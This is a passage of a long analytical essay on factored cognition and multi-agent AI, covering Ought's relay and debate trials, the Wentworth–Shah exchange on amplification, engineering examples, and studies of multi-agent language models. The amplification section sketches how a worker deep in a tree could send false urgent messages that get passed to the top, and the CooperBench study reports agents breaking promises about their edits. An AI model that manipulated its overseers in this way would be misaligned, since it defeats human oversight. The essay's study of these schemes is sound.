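The relay solved only four of the 40 problems, but 48 hours allowed an average of just 72 minutes for each, about what one person might have needed. A relay half as efficient as a single programmer would also have left most of the problems unfinished. On one problem, Prize Strings, three players built on each other's work and got the answer in three turns. On another, players took 13 turns and reached an answer that was off by about a hundred-millionth.

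The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, in which they had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. They made good progress, but one line of the program marked the first digit of each number as not yet seen, so it would reject 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. The mistake was still there when the last player stopped, and it probably contributed to the failure.

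A small test would have exposed the error. Among ten-digit numbers, only 9876543210 qualifies, and the faulty program would have found none. But a player would have to understand the problem to think of that test, and distrust the program enough to run it. Each player had ten minutes to do both with code that strangers had written.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the earlier work took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when someone had already specified a step to do. One problem about prime numbers needed a routine that quickly tests whether a number is prime. A competent programmer can write one in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

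Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who advised him, concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on such problems. They hedged because they had made no rigorous comparison. A few volunteers did much of the work, which was spread thinly over the 40 problems. In a year-end update, Ought (2018) added that some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so the splitting might not be what caused a failure. New players also tended to push the solution forward when they should have prepared the next person's turn, and they took several attempts to learn this.

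### What reading in costs

Players in the relay also need time to catch up. If catching up takes seven of a player's ten minutes, only three are left for new work, so a 60-minute problem needs at least 20 players. If it takes all ten minutes, no number of players is enough.

Each player adds notes, which moves a chain from the first case towards the second. Suppose the problem takes two minutes to read and each earlier player's notes take another half minute. The first player works for 8 minutes, the second for 7.5 and the sixteenth for half a minute. The seventeenth has time only to read. The chain does 68 minutes of work in total, no matter how many people join afterwards. That is enough for a 60-minute problem, which the eleventh player finishes, but not for a 90-minute one.

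| Length of a turn | Reading time each player adds | Most work the chain can ever do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 36 minutes |
| 10 minutes | ½ minute | 68 minutes |
| 20 minutes | ½ minute | 5½ hours |
| 30 minutes | ½ minute | 13 hours |

Slightly longer turns and short notes therefore help a great deal. Players in the relay learned for themselves to keep the notes short. They crossed out dead ends and added labels in square brackets so that later players could see what to skip, and on one problem about prime numbers they spent several turns just tidying the document.

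The primality test avoids the problem because its author had to read only one line, but someone else had to spend the full reading time to see that the group needed the test. The figures also apply better to people than to language models. Ten pages filled a relay player's whole turn, but a current model can take in many times that amount at once. For a model, reading time matters less than whether the brief contains the right information.

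A chain of people can also improve its work while passing on very little, if every attempt gets a score. In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019, players adjusted weights on a wheel's spokes to make it roll down a track faster. Each player had a few tries, then passed only the last settings and the resulting speeds to the next person. The wheels got faster along the chain, although later players understood the physics no better than earlier ones. When players also passed on a written theory, their successors tried fewer kinds of wheel. But the players always knew how fast their wheel had gone, whereas a group choosing a research question may wait years for comparable feedback.

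### Ninety seconds in a tree

Relay players could read everything their predecessors had left. Mosaic, a web app that Ought built at about the same time, came closer to HCH. Each participant saw one question in a separate workspace and could answer it or split it into smaller questions for others. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions they had 90 seconds for each workspace and worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

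Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took groups at least one to two hours, or 6 to 24 times as long. If Ought meant hours on the clock, the total labour was even greater, since several people worked at once. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought that with more time and practice the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably, and described splitting up problems as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

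Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made participants rush frantically, so Ought came to prefer limiting the text going into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants who had read everything and had unlimited time. They answered the sub-questions that seemed easy to split, so that the others could work on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of labour, but if Ought misjudged which sub-questions were easy to split, a tree with oracles doesn't show that splitting works.

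In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up the work of solving a problem to having them split up the work of judging answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that solving any interesting task in pieces needed extremely large trees of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If a system that works on the whole problem can already produce good answers, workers who each see only a small part might only need to tell the good answers from the bad.

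In the new game, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters of the review, which was never all of it. Two experts had read the whole review and each proposed an answer, but one of them was trying to mislead the judge. Both had to quote the review accurately. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge with the same limits had to choose between them. That judge could also ask questions, which were settled in the same way.

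These trees also grew too large. One reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, and after more than two months its top-level question still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to follow, and whoever lost that branch lost the whole game. This makes the trees finish, but it relies on the honest expert picking the branch where the dishonest answer is weakest.

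After the relay, Goldhaber and Evans hoped that players would develop better strategies with experience. But in the 2019 games, Ought found that players did not develop good strategies by playing, because they invented tricks that suited only the game's rules and the music reviews. It decided that a few people should work on strategies full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

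### Judging an argument one step at a time

The next trial, by Ought (2020), was smaller and had clearer results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. The trial produced 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments.

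| What the judges' verdicts rested on | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Sub-claims and quotations, each step judged separately | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and judges who saw pieces of the argument did somewhat better. However, Ought chose the passing marks to suit each row after seeing the data. With other passing marks, the figure for the bottom row fell to 59% or 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not show that two layers of argument beat one. Its own staff, who knew the purpose of the trial, wrote the claims.

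The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations used to support it, Ebert called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant adults who behave like children, which is clear from the whole review because it mentions that one of them has a college degree and includes other remarks that point the same way. This evidence could not all fit in a 200-character quotation. In another case, two paragraphs made it plain that Ebert liked a film, although no sentence in them praised it.

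These small examples of the difficulty with briefs come from texts of about a page. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain why a quotation misleads, instead of only quoting against it. That would probably have settled the case of the activists, since the expert could have said "these people are adults" and supported it with evidence. The review with implicit praise is harder, because the evidence is the effect of a whole paragraph on someone who reads it through.

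In another failure, judges accepted an argument that a critic was glad a banned Chinese film had spread its political message around the world. The sub-claims showed that he was glad the film had spread and that he discussed its politics. Each sounded relevant, and the judges did not notice that none of them connected his pleasure to the politics. He was in fact glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread.

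### What companies show

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the relay had gone as anyone who has worked in a company should have expected. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, he passed on one player's account that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the problem in a few minutes. Some of the relay's record fits this account, but Prize Strings doesn't, and no single player rescued the 41-player chain.

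Wentworth's main evidence came from companies, not from Ought. A company that could split thinking into independent pieces would save a lot of money, yet in his experience companies with more than a dozen people do it badly, even when everyone is honest and trying to help. He accepted that some work divides well, such as work on a production line or trade in interchangeable goods. But making AI safe involves many sub-problems, and he thought a single one that doesn't divide could spoil the result.

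Wentworth also discussed a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, to pair a person who has a problem but no expertise with a model that has the expertise, and see whether they can match a human expert. He said that business owners and lawyers run this experiment whenever they draw up a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the pair would.

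Suppose a baker leases an oven, and the contract lets the supplier take it away for a week's maintenance at two weeks' notice. The clause is standard, so the lawyer has no reason to mention it. The baker sells a third of her year's bread in December but doesn't think to say so. Someone who knew both things would strike out the clause. The lawyer and the baker can talk for as long as they like, which bounded workers with a one-page brief cannot do.

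The comparison has limits. Wentworth reported what he had seen and expected, without measurements. A lawyer who charges by the hour also stops asking questions sooner than a machine would. A machine could ask 200 dull questions about the baker's year, and one of them might well be about busy months. One reader objected that such cases are hard because two human brains communicate slowly, which need not limit AI systems in the same way.

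Another reader pointed out that groups achieve things that individuals can't. Among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly all those that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Also, 100 people working for a month put in 100 times as much labour as one person, while the objection to bounded work is about whether they could match one person if none of them did a large share of the job.

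A reader with experience of a handful of programming projects suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. By this rule, 100 people produce ten times as much as one person in the same time. If each of them has only a hundredth of the time, together they produce a tenth of what one person would in the full time. Members of real teams also remember yesterday's work, so people who forgot it would presumably do even worse.

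One reader remarked that a company whose work could not be divided would have no reason to hire more people. Large companies therefore show that many problems can be divided, but not what share of all problems can be.

### Whether copies would do better than employees

Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, predicted that the cubes puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. If he needed five hours, the relay would need more than 250, or over 1,500 players working ten minutes each. His rough model of the game implied that the group would never finish unless one player could solve the puzzle outright in under ten minutes, though he admitted that it left out clever strategies the players might develop. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, for which he pictured the fifth player ignoring the notes, working out the answer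 and leaving instructions for the others to turn into code. Ought's problems were too short to test his figure of 50, but the account that reached Wentworth closely resembles what Shah pictured for the 45-minute problem.

Shah nevertheless remained optimistic about amplification, partly because he thought that employees have their own aims, while copies of an AI might all simply be trying to do the task. The researcher Wei Dai supported him on this point. He argued that economists assume people's interests differ when they explain why firms exist and why markets waste resources, and that most of the waste disappears from their models without this assumption. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had many coordination problems.

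A member of a shared house described a similar case from the first year of the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what each could safely do. The negotiations stopped when everyone agreed to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of infection they took on. Until then, despite their goodwill, they had not known how much a trip mattered to the person who wanted to make it. Dai answered that finding out such things takes a lot of work, which matters less to a system with practically unlimited free labour. The relay supports Wentworth on this point, since the volunteers all wanted to solve the puzzle and still got in each other's way.

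Shah's second difference is in **the effort of working out a protocol**, meaning rules about who does what and how they report it. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas a developer can work out one elaborate procedure and give it to every copy of its model. Wentworth accepted this, but said that proposals should then state openly that they depend on it, and that people should be testing it on humans. Ought's trials never tested such a protocol. By the end of 2018, participants in Mosaic had not settled basic norms, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use, and after the 2019 games Ought decided to design strategies itself. So none of these trials measured what a practised team with a good protocol can do.

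Shah also argued that a large enough tree of workers can use strategies that no human organisation could. After 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each, a model stands in for a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰, though he conceded that the model would probably be a poor approximation of it. Wentworth answered that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend anything by supposing that it behaves differently at an enormous scale.

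A larger tree might even do harm. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and return a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. Most such messages would be stopped, but in a large enough tree some would persuade every worker above to pass them on, whether or not they were true, and without any worker intending this. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence from real organisations that it is enough on its own to make teams useless.

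Shah's last difference was that large organisations attract clumsy rules from outside. A reader asked whether requiring AI workers to keep their reasoning readable, so that people can give feedback on it, would be such a rule. Shah was unsure about the requirement, but he mostly disagreed that the feedback would do the same harm as outside rules, because he expected people to give it far more attention than outsiders give to the rules they force on bureaucracies.

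In another discussion, a reader suggested to Shah that amplification might work even if no human experiment, such as having people who have not read a textbook solve its hardest exercise in short turns, could demonstrate it. Shah agreed, and added that Ought had chosen tasks whose solution would help build a case for safety, not tasks whose failure would refute the idea. On this view, the result of four solved puzzles out of 40 is weak evidence against amplification. On Wentworth's view it hardly matters either, because he thought ordinary working life had already supplied far more evidence than any experiment could, at much lower cost.

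Shah and Wentworth came closest to agreeing when they imagined copies of themselves. Shah thought that a coalition of Shahs would do much better than one, once they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he did, but he pictured them working side by side in small groups, writing to one another on forums and offering bounties for solutions, with no tree. He thought most of them would politely refuse to take part in HCH.

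## Design work in which every part affects the others

Language models would lose less time reading one another's notes than Ought's relay players did. But in any design work, each part can work well on its own and the whole can still fail, and faster reading does little to prevent that.

The price fix that broke the online shop's tax calculation involved only two parts and one shared fact, but large designs have hundreds of such links. Bounded workers can share the job if most of these links connect parts within the same worker's piece. Otherwise, every brief has to describe much of the rest of the design.

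### Rooms, watches and operating systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described the favourable case in a 1962 essay, *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies across the building in the morning, the cubicles in any one room even out within hours, while the rooms take days. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, someone needs to know about the other cubicles in that room. Predicting the room's temperature over a week takes only the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

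A brief for work on one room can therefore be short. Simon thought that most complex systems in nature have this structure, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of a call while a watchmaker adds each part, Hora completes a group in 90% of his attempts, while Tempus completes a watch in about 43 attempts out of a million.

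Bounded workers stop even more often than the watchmakers, so they need pieces that hold together when work stops. Hora had such pieces because somebody had designed the watch that way, and the designer presumably understood the whole watch well enough to know where it could be divided.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought a design needs such a person throughout. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he argued that a system's most important quality is conceptual integrity, meaning that all of it follows one set of design ideas. A user who learns that the escape key cancels an action in one window expects it to do the same in every window. If it saves the file in another, the program is worse to use, even if each window's designer had a good reason for the choice. Brooks believed this unity has to come from one mind, or from a few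 minds that agree.

Brooks learned this from managing OS/360. Ten architects had offered to write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Brooks gave the job instead to the 150 people who would build the control program, because they promised to finish on time and would otherwise have had nothing to do. They also finished three months late, and Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to the debugging. This is one manager's guess about one project, but he was admitting his own mistake.

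Brooks wanted a few people to decide what the user would see and write it down, and many others to build from that description. His view supports the premise that design requires understanding the whole, but it leaves a great deal of work to people who see only a part, as long as the designers stay for the whole project and can answer questions.

### The laser and the algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, doubts that even the building can be divided so neatly. In 2021 he described the team of ten whose members understand one another's work so well because they keep explaining it, and he repeated the argument in a comment on Wentworth's essay. His reason was that "all abstractions are leaky". Any short description of a component leaves something out, and that omission eventually matters to somebody else's component.

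In his last job Byrnes often sketched the algorithms for a project, added up how much light would reach the detector, read data sheets for lasers and for FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange), and worked out what the users needed. He was not the best person for any of these tasks, but he did them all because a laser problem is sometimes best solved with a different algorithm, and a chip problem can disappear once somebody realizes that the users want something slightly different from what the team assumed.

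Suppose a team is building an instrument that measures distance by timing a reflected laser pulse. The signal has to be 10 times as strong as the noise, but the prototype's is only twice as strong. A specialist who is responsible only for the laser will look for one that is five times as bright, which costs more, runs hotter and may be unsafe for eyes. A signal-processing specialist will suggest averaging 25 pulses, which reduces random noise by a factor of √25 = 5 without changing the signal. The chip then has to add up 25 readings, and each measurement takes 25 times as long, which is fine for measuring a wall but may be useless for measuring a moving car. Finding the cheaper solution therefore requires considering the laser, the algorithm, the chip and the user together.

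Bounded workers could still find it. The laser worker could answer that no safe laser is bright enough, and the worker above could ask whether some other part of the instrument can make up the difference. This takes a few more rounds of questions and works only if somebody thinks to ask them.

Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to people, since few engineers know both lasers and signal processing. Every copy of a large language model has been trained on textbooks about both. A copy would probably suggest averaging if the brief described the problem ("the signal is five times too weak") instead of the expected solution ("find a brighter laser"). But it could not know that the customers measure walls unless somebody told it. Byrnes noted that even the keenest advocates of factored cognition say only that it might work and is worth trying. He found that hard to dispute but preferred to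 spend his time on other ideas.

### Forty-five dependencies

A planner can try to write every dependency into the briefs. Suppose a design has ten components and any two might depend on each other, which makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The planner describes 40 of them, and each of the five omissions has an independent 10% chance of breaking the design. The design then works with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it fails about two times in five even though the briefs cover 89% of the pairs.

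The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components. Brooks used the same count to explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. If the planner goes on missing one dependency in nine, larger designs soon become hopeless, unless each component depends on only a few others:

| Components | Chance that the design holds if every pair is linked | The same if each component is linked to four others |
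|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 79% |
| 20 | 11% | 63% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 39% |

The right-hand column represents Simon's nearly decomposable system. With 40 components, how the design is divided makes a difference of several thousandfold, and no realistic improvement in the briefs could make up for dividing it badly.

These figures assume a single attempt with no corrections. In the ten-component case, the expected number of broken dependencies is one half, and if a test locates the fault, the planner can add a line to two briefs and try again. The 59% is a nuisance in software, where a programmer can run such a test in seconds, but a serious risk for a satellite, whose first full test may come after launch. Some faults also need three components at once, like the laser, the algorithm and the impatient user. Ten components contain 120 groups of three, and a planner who checks only pairs can miss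 all the faults of this kind.

### Errors from splitting, from length and from merging

Leaving a job undivided also causes errors, because a language model makes more mistakes as its input gets longer. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out when these errors outweigh the errors caused by splitting. Their system cuts a long text into chunks, gives each chunk to a worker, and has a manager combine the workers' notes. They attribute the system's errors to three causes: a clue may be spread over several chunks, so that no worker sees all of it; the workers may misread their own chunks; and the manager may combine good notes badly.

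They measure each loss as a ratio of two scores. Suppose a perfect answer scores 100. If workers took the best notes that the system's format allows, and the best possible manager combined them, the answer might score 90. The system's actual manager might score 81 with the same notes, and about 65 with the notes that real workers write. The three ratios are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and their product, 0.65, is the share of a perfect score that the system earns. Better workers could raise the score to 81 at most. Getting past 90 would require dividing the text among workers differently or using a format that lets them write down more.

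Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on six tasks. They found three patterns on texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

| Main source of error | Task | Result of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| None of any size | Find the value stored under a given key | Little difference |
| The length of the text | Find the k-th smallest number in a list, summarise, answer questions | As good as one reader of the whole text, or better |
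| The splitting | Name a character whose name is masked in a script | Worse than one reader |

Identifying the masked character is hard to divide among workers because the clues depend on each other. She may mention a sick brother in one scene, and 60 pages later someone else may name the brother's sister. Neither scene identifies her alone, and the worker who reads the first has no reason to note the brother. When the researchers let neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens, the benefits were mixed and mostly marginal. Overlap helps only with clues close to either side of a cut, and these were probably much further apart.

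How well splitting a job works depends heavily on the instructions. Suppose the job is to find the second-smallest number in a list. One worker's chunk holds 3, 8 and 11, and another's holds 5, 6 and 9. If each worker answers the original question, the manager receives 8 and 6 but not the right answer, 5. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can pick out 5. A language model acting as planner made this change to the instructions, and its versions worked clearly better than simple ones that told each worker to solve its piece in isolation. So a worker who sees only part of the job may need a different question from the original one, and whoever writes that question has to know how the manager will use the answer.

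The researchers also found a way to choose the chunk size with little computation. They tried each size on ten randomly chosen documents and used the best one. In five of six combinations of model and task, this did as well as an exhaustive search. So a planner can find a good chunk size by trial, without understanding the texts. Choosing how to divide a design is harder, because a planner has many more options and may learn only at the end whether the division was good.

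One weakness is that nobody can observe the three losses directly, since nobody has the perfect notes or the perfect manager. Xu and colleagues infer the losses from how scores change with chunk size and how those scores compare with a single reader's. The claim that splitting causes most of the error in the masked-character task therefore partly restates the finding that splitting did badly there.

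### When splitting is bound to win

Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting eventually wins, given two assumptions. They define a loss as minus the logarithm of the share of the score that survives, so that losses add up. The first assumption is that a single reader's loss grows faster than in proportion to the length of the text. The second is that splitting costs at most a fixed amount per chunk, including the cost of merging. Beyond some length, even a group of weaker models then beats one strong model. With invented figures, where a text has T thousand tokens, a single reader loses 0.0001 × T² and a split group loses 0.005 × T:

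| Length in tokens | Share of the score one reader keeps | Share a split group keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 96% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 200,000 | 2% | 37% |

The group wins on the longest text, but with 37% of the score it may still be useless.

Highly connected design work breaks the second assumption. If every pair of components is linked and the briefs omit a fixed share of the links, the loss from splitting grows with the square of the number of components, as in the column that fell to 0.01%. Both losses may then grow at the same rate, and the proof no longer determines which arrangement does better. The result supports bounded work on long jobs whose pieces are loosely linked, but it doesn't show whether bounded work is better or worse for long jobs in which everything affects everything else.

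The single reader's loss also depends on the model, and it has shrunk in the best ones. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, had models solve several unrelated problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, in one go, and scored only the last answer. The five open-weights models (which anyone can download and run), with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. The researchers conclude that a model's earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus held up better, although cost limited their test to comparing one problem with four.

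Part of the fall may be due to the token limit. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached 128,000 tokens before finishing, and a model reaches that limit sooner when it has to solve several problems first.

They suggest that models should clear their view between steps or hand steps to sub-agents, in effect proposing bounded work inside a single reasoner. They leave open how large a step should be. Clearing the view does no harm in their test, because the earlier problems don't affect the last one. But a designer who clears away the laser calculation before choosing the algorithm may lose the fact that the laser is too weak.

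### Two companies that drew opposite lessons

In June 2025, two companies that build AI agents published seemingly conflicting advice within a day of each other. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, repeatedly until it finishes a task.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of the company's Claude model that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent makes a plan, sends sub-agents to research different aspects of the question at the same time, reads what they find, and decides whether to send more. It saves the plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents under a Claude Opus 4 lead did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own test. In one example, the team found the board members of every information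 technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Each company's board can be researched separately, like the neighbourhoods in the search for a house. The comparison also didn't control for effort. By Anthropic's figures, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the team could probably do nearly four times as much reading and thinking as the single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic itself says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

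The team also made early mistakes on bounded work. When the lead agent gave sub-agents short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's search for current supply problems. Briefs worked better when they contained an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. The lead could not correct a sub-agent that was already working, and sub-agents could not talk to each other. The lead and a final agent that added citations produced the finished report, so the team always had one member who could see the whole.

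Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems were, at the time, a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend on one another in many ways. It gave programming as an example, because most programming tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents the advice of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One sub-agent is assigned the moving background and another the bird. The first misunderstands its brief and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario. The second builds a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a final agent then has to combine the two faulty parts.

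Copying the original request into both briefs may not be enough. By the time an agent divides up a job, it has usually talked with the user and looked things up, and any detail of that may change how a sub-agent should read the request. Yan therefore recommends passing on the complete record of what earlier agents did. Even then, the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles, because the two sub-agents worked at the same time and couldn't see each other's choices. Every action involves small unwritten decisions, here about colour, outline and speed, and those decisions can conflict. Yan thinks developers should by default rule out any design that lets this happen. The simplest alternative is one agent that does everything in order.

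On a long enough job, that agent fills its context window. For that case, Yan suggests having a separate model compress the history into its key details and decisions, which he calls hard to get right. Cognition trained a smaller model to do this. After a compression, the agent is like the next player in Ought's relay, who has only the notes to go by. So even an agent that starts with the full context ends up writing briefs to itself, and those can also leave things out.

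He also reports a case in which splitting the work between just two models failed. In 2024 many large models were bad at editing files precisely, so developers had them describe a change in words and gave the description to a small model, which rewrote the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because of slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025 it was more common for a single model to both decide on the edit and make it.

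Yan gives no measurements, only lessons from trial and error, and Cognition was selling a single-agent product. Anthropic sells tokens, so it stands to gain from a method that uses 15 times as many. But the two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Sub-agents that write make decisions that constrain the others, while those that only read can't contradict one another's work because they produce nothing but notes. Yan points out that in June 2025 the sub-agents in Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, mostly answered questions and wrote no code, and the main agent did not work alongside them.

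Anthropic has since loosened the rule. In February 2026 it gave Claude Code an experimental mode in which a team of agents works in parallel and exchanges messages. The instructions for this mode still recommended a single agent for sequential steps, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. Yan had expected agents to become able to work together as they got better at communicating with people.

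### One agent against several, with equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes a fair comparison between one agent and a team by giving both the same tools and the same number of tokens. It covers 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The teams were made up of workers who never talk to each other, workers under a coordinator, workers who talk directly to each other, or a mixture.

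| Task | Team's result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better with a coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9.2% better when workers talk directly, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning in the building game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse in every arrangement |

An analyst can study revenue, costs and competitors separately and combine the findings afterwards. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step uses up materials and so changes which steps are possible next. A team must use part of its budget to tell its members about those changes, and with a fixed budget that leaves less for planning. Mistakes also spread. By Kim's measure, workers who never talked to each other amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for workers under a coordinator.

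Teams also stopped helping, or made results worse, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Mingyan Gao and colleagues similarly found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (2025) that the advantage of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. People who choose a crowd of bounded workers for safety would therefore give up more ability with each new model, at least on tasks that one agent can already manage. On harder tasks the team might keep its advantage.

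The Minecraft result does not show that a team with an unlimited budget would fail. Inefficient teams do worse on a fixed budget, but defenders of iterated amplification are willing to accept inefficiency. *CooperBench* (Arpandeep Khatua, Hao Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to design work. Two agents each add a feature to the same program. Either feature can be built separately, but the changes clash unless the agents coordinate, which they can do by sending each other messages. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that built both features. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong, and agents broke promises about what they would change. Communication reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate.

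In this test, the two parts were small enough for one agent to handle easily, so splitting them between two agents could only make the result worse. The test is still a good way to isolate the harm caused by dependence between the parts. Both agents had the necessary skill and a channel for asking questions, and they failed mainly at working out what the other needed to know.

### A compiler and a port

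*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates the programming language C into instructions for a processor. Nobody coordinated the copies. In each session, a copy started with no memory of earlier sessions, read the notes in the shared files, claimed a task and began. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the multimillion-line core of an operating system. These sessions were much longer than Ought's ten minutes, but they show that workers who remember nothing between sessions can build something with many interacting parts.

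The project went smoothly while the copies had hundreds of separate small tests to pass, since each could fix a different failure. But compiling the kernel was a single large test, so all 16 copies hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down further. This let each copy work on a different bug in different files. Carlini needed another method to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

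Carlini, who saw the whole project, worked out how to split it, which was possible only because a finished compiler already existed for comparison. Near the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. He tried hard to overcome some of the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed.

A larger example followed in July 2026, when about 50 workflows (automated sequences of work by AI agents) ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting a program means rebuilding it for a new language or platform while keeping its behaviour. Workers who each see only a small part of a port have unusual help, because they can look up in the old code almost anything about what a piece should do, including details that no planner thought to cover in a brief. Bun also has a large collection of automatic tests. And because its developers intend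 it to replace Node.js, an older program with the same purpose, Node's documentation and tests specify much of Bun's behaviour as well.

With that help, an omitted dependency need not cause much trouble. Suppose a worker rewrites the part that opens files without knowing that another part expects errors in a particular form. A test fails, and the worker or a successor can look up the form in the old code. Most of the 45 dependencies in the ten-component design would be recorded somewhere, even if no brief mentioned them. Tests still miss some things, such as odd behaviour that users rely on and nobody thought to check. They are also less useful for checking speed, one of Bun's main attractions. A timing test can show that the new version is slower without showing which of many rewritten pieces is responsible, or whether the delay comes from how two of them pass data to each other.

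A port can also keep the decisions that shaped the original design. Bun runs JavaScript with the engine from Apple's Safari browser, while Node uses the one from Google's Chrome. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, chose Safari's engine early, largely because he wanted programs to start quickly. The choice affects how much memory Bun uses and how nearly every other part exchanges data with the running program. A worker on the 2026 port could find this decision in the code, but a worker told to "choose an engine" at the start of the project would have needed to know what Sumner wanted Bun to be good at, which no test could have shown.

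## Research taste: choosing what to try

Jarred Sumner chose an engine for Bun based on what he judged would matter to people who didn't yet use the program. Researchers make such judgements throughout a project, and research taste is the skill of making good ones before there is any proof. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill in language models, separates strategic taste (which goal to pursue) from tactical taste (how to reach it).

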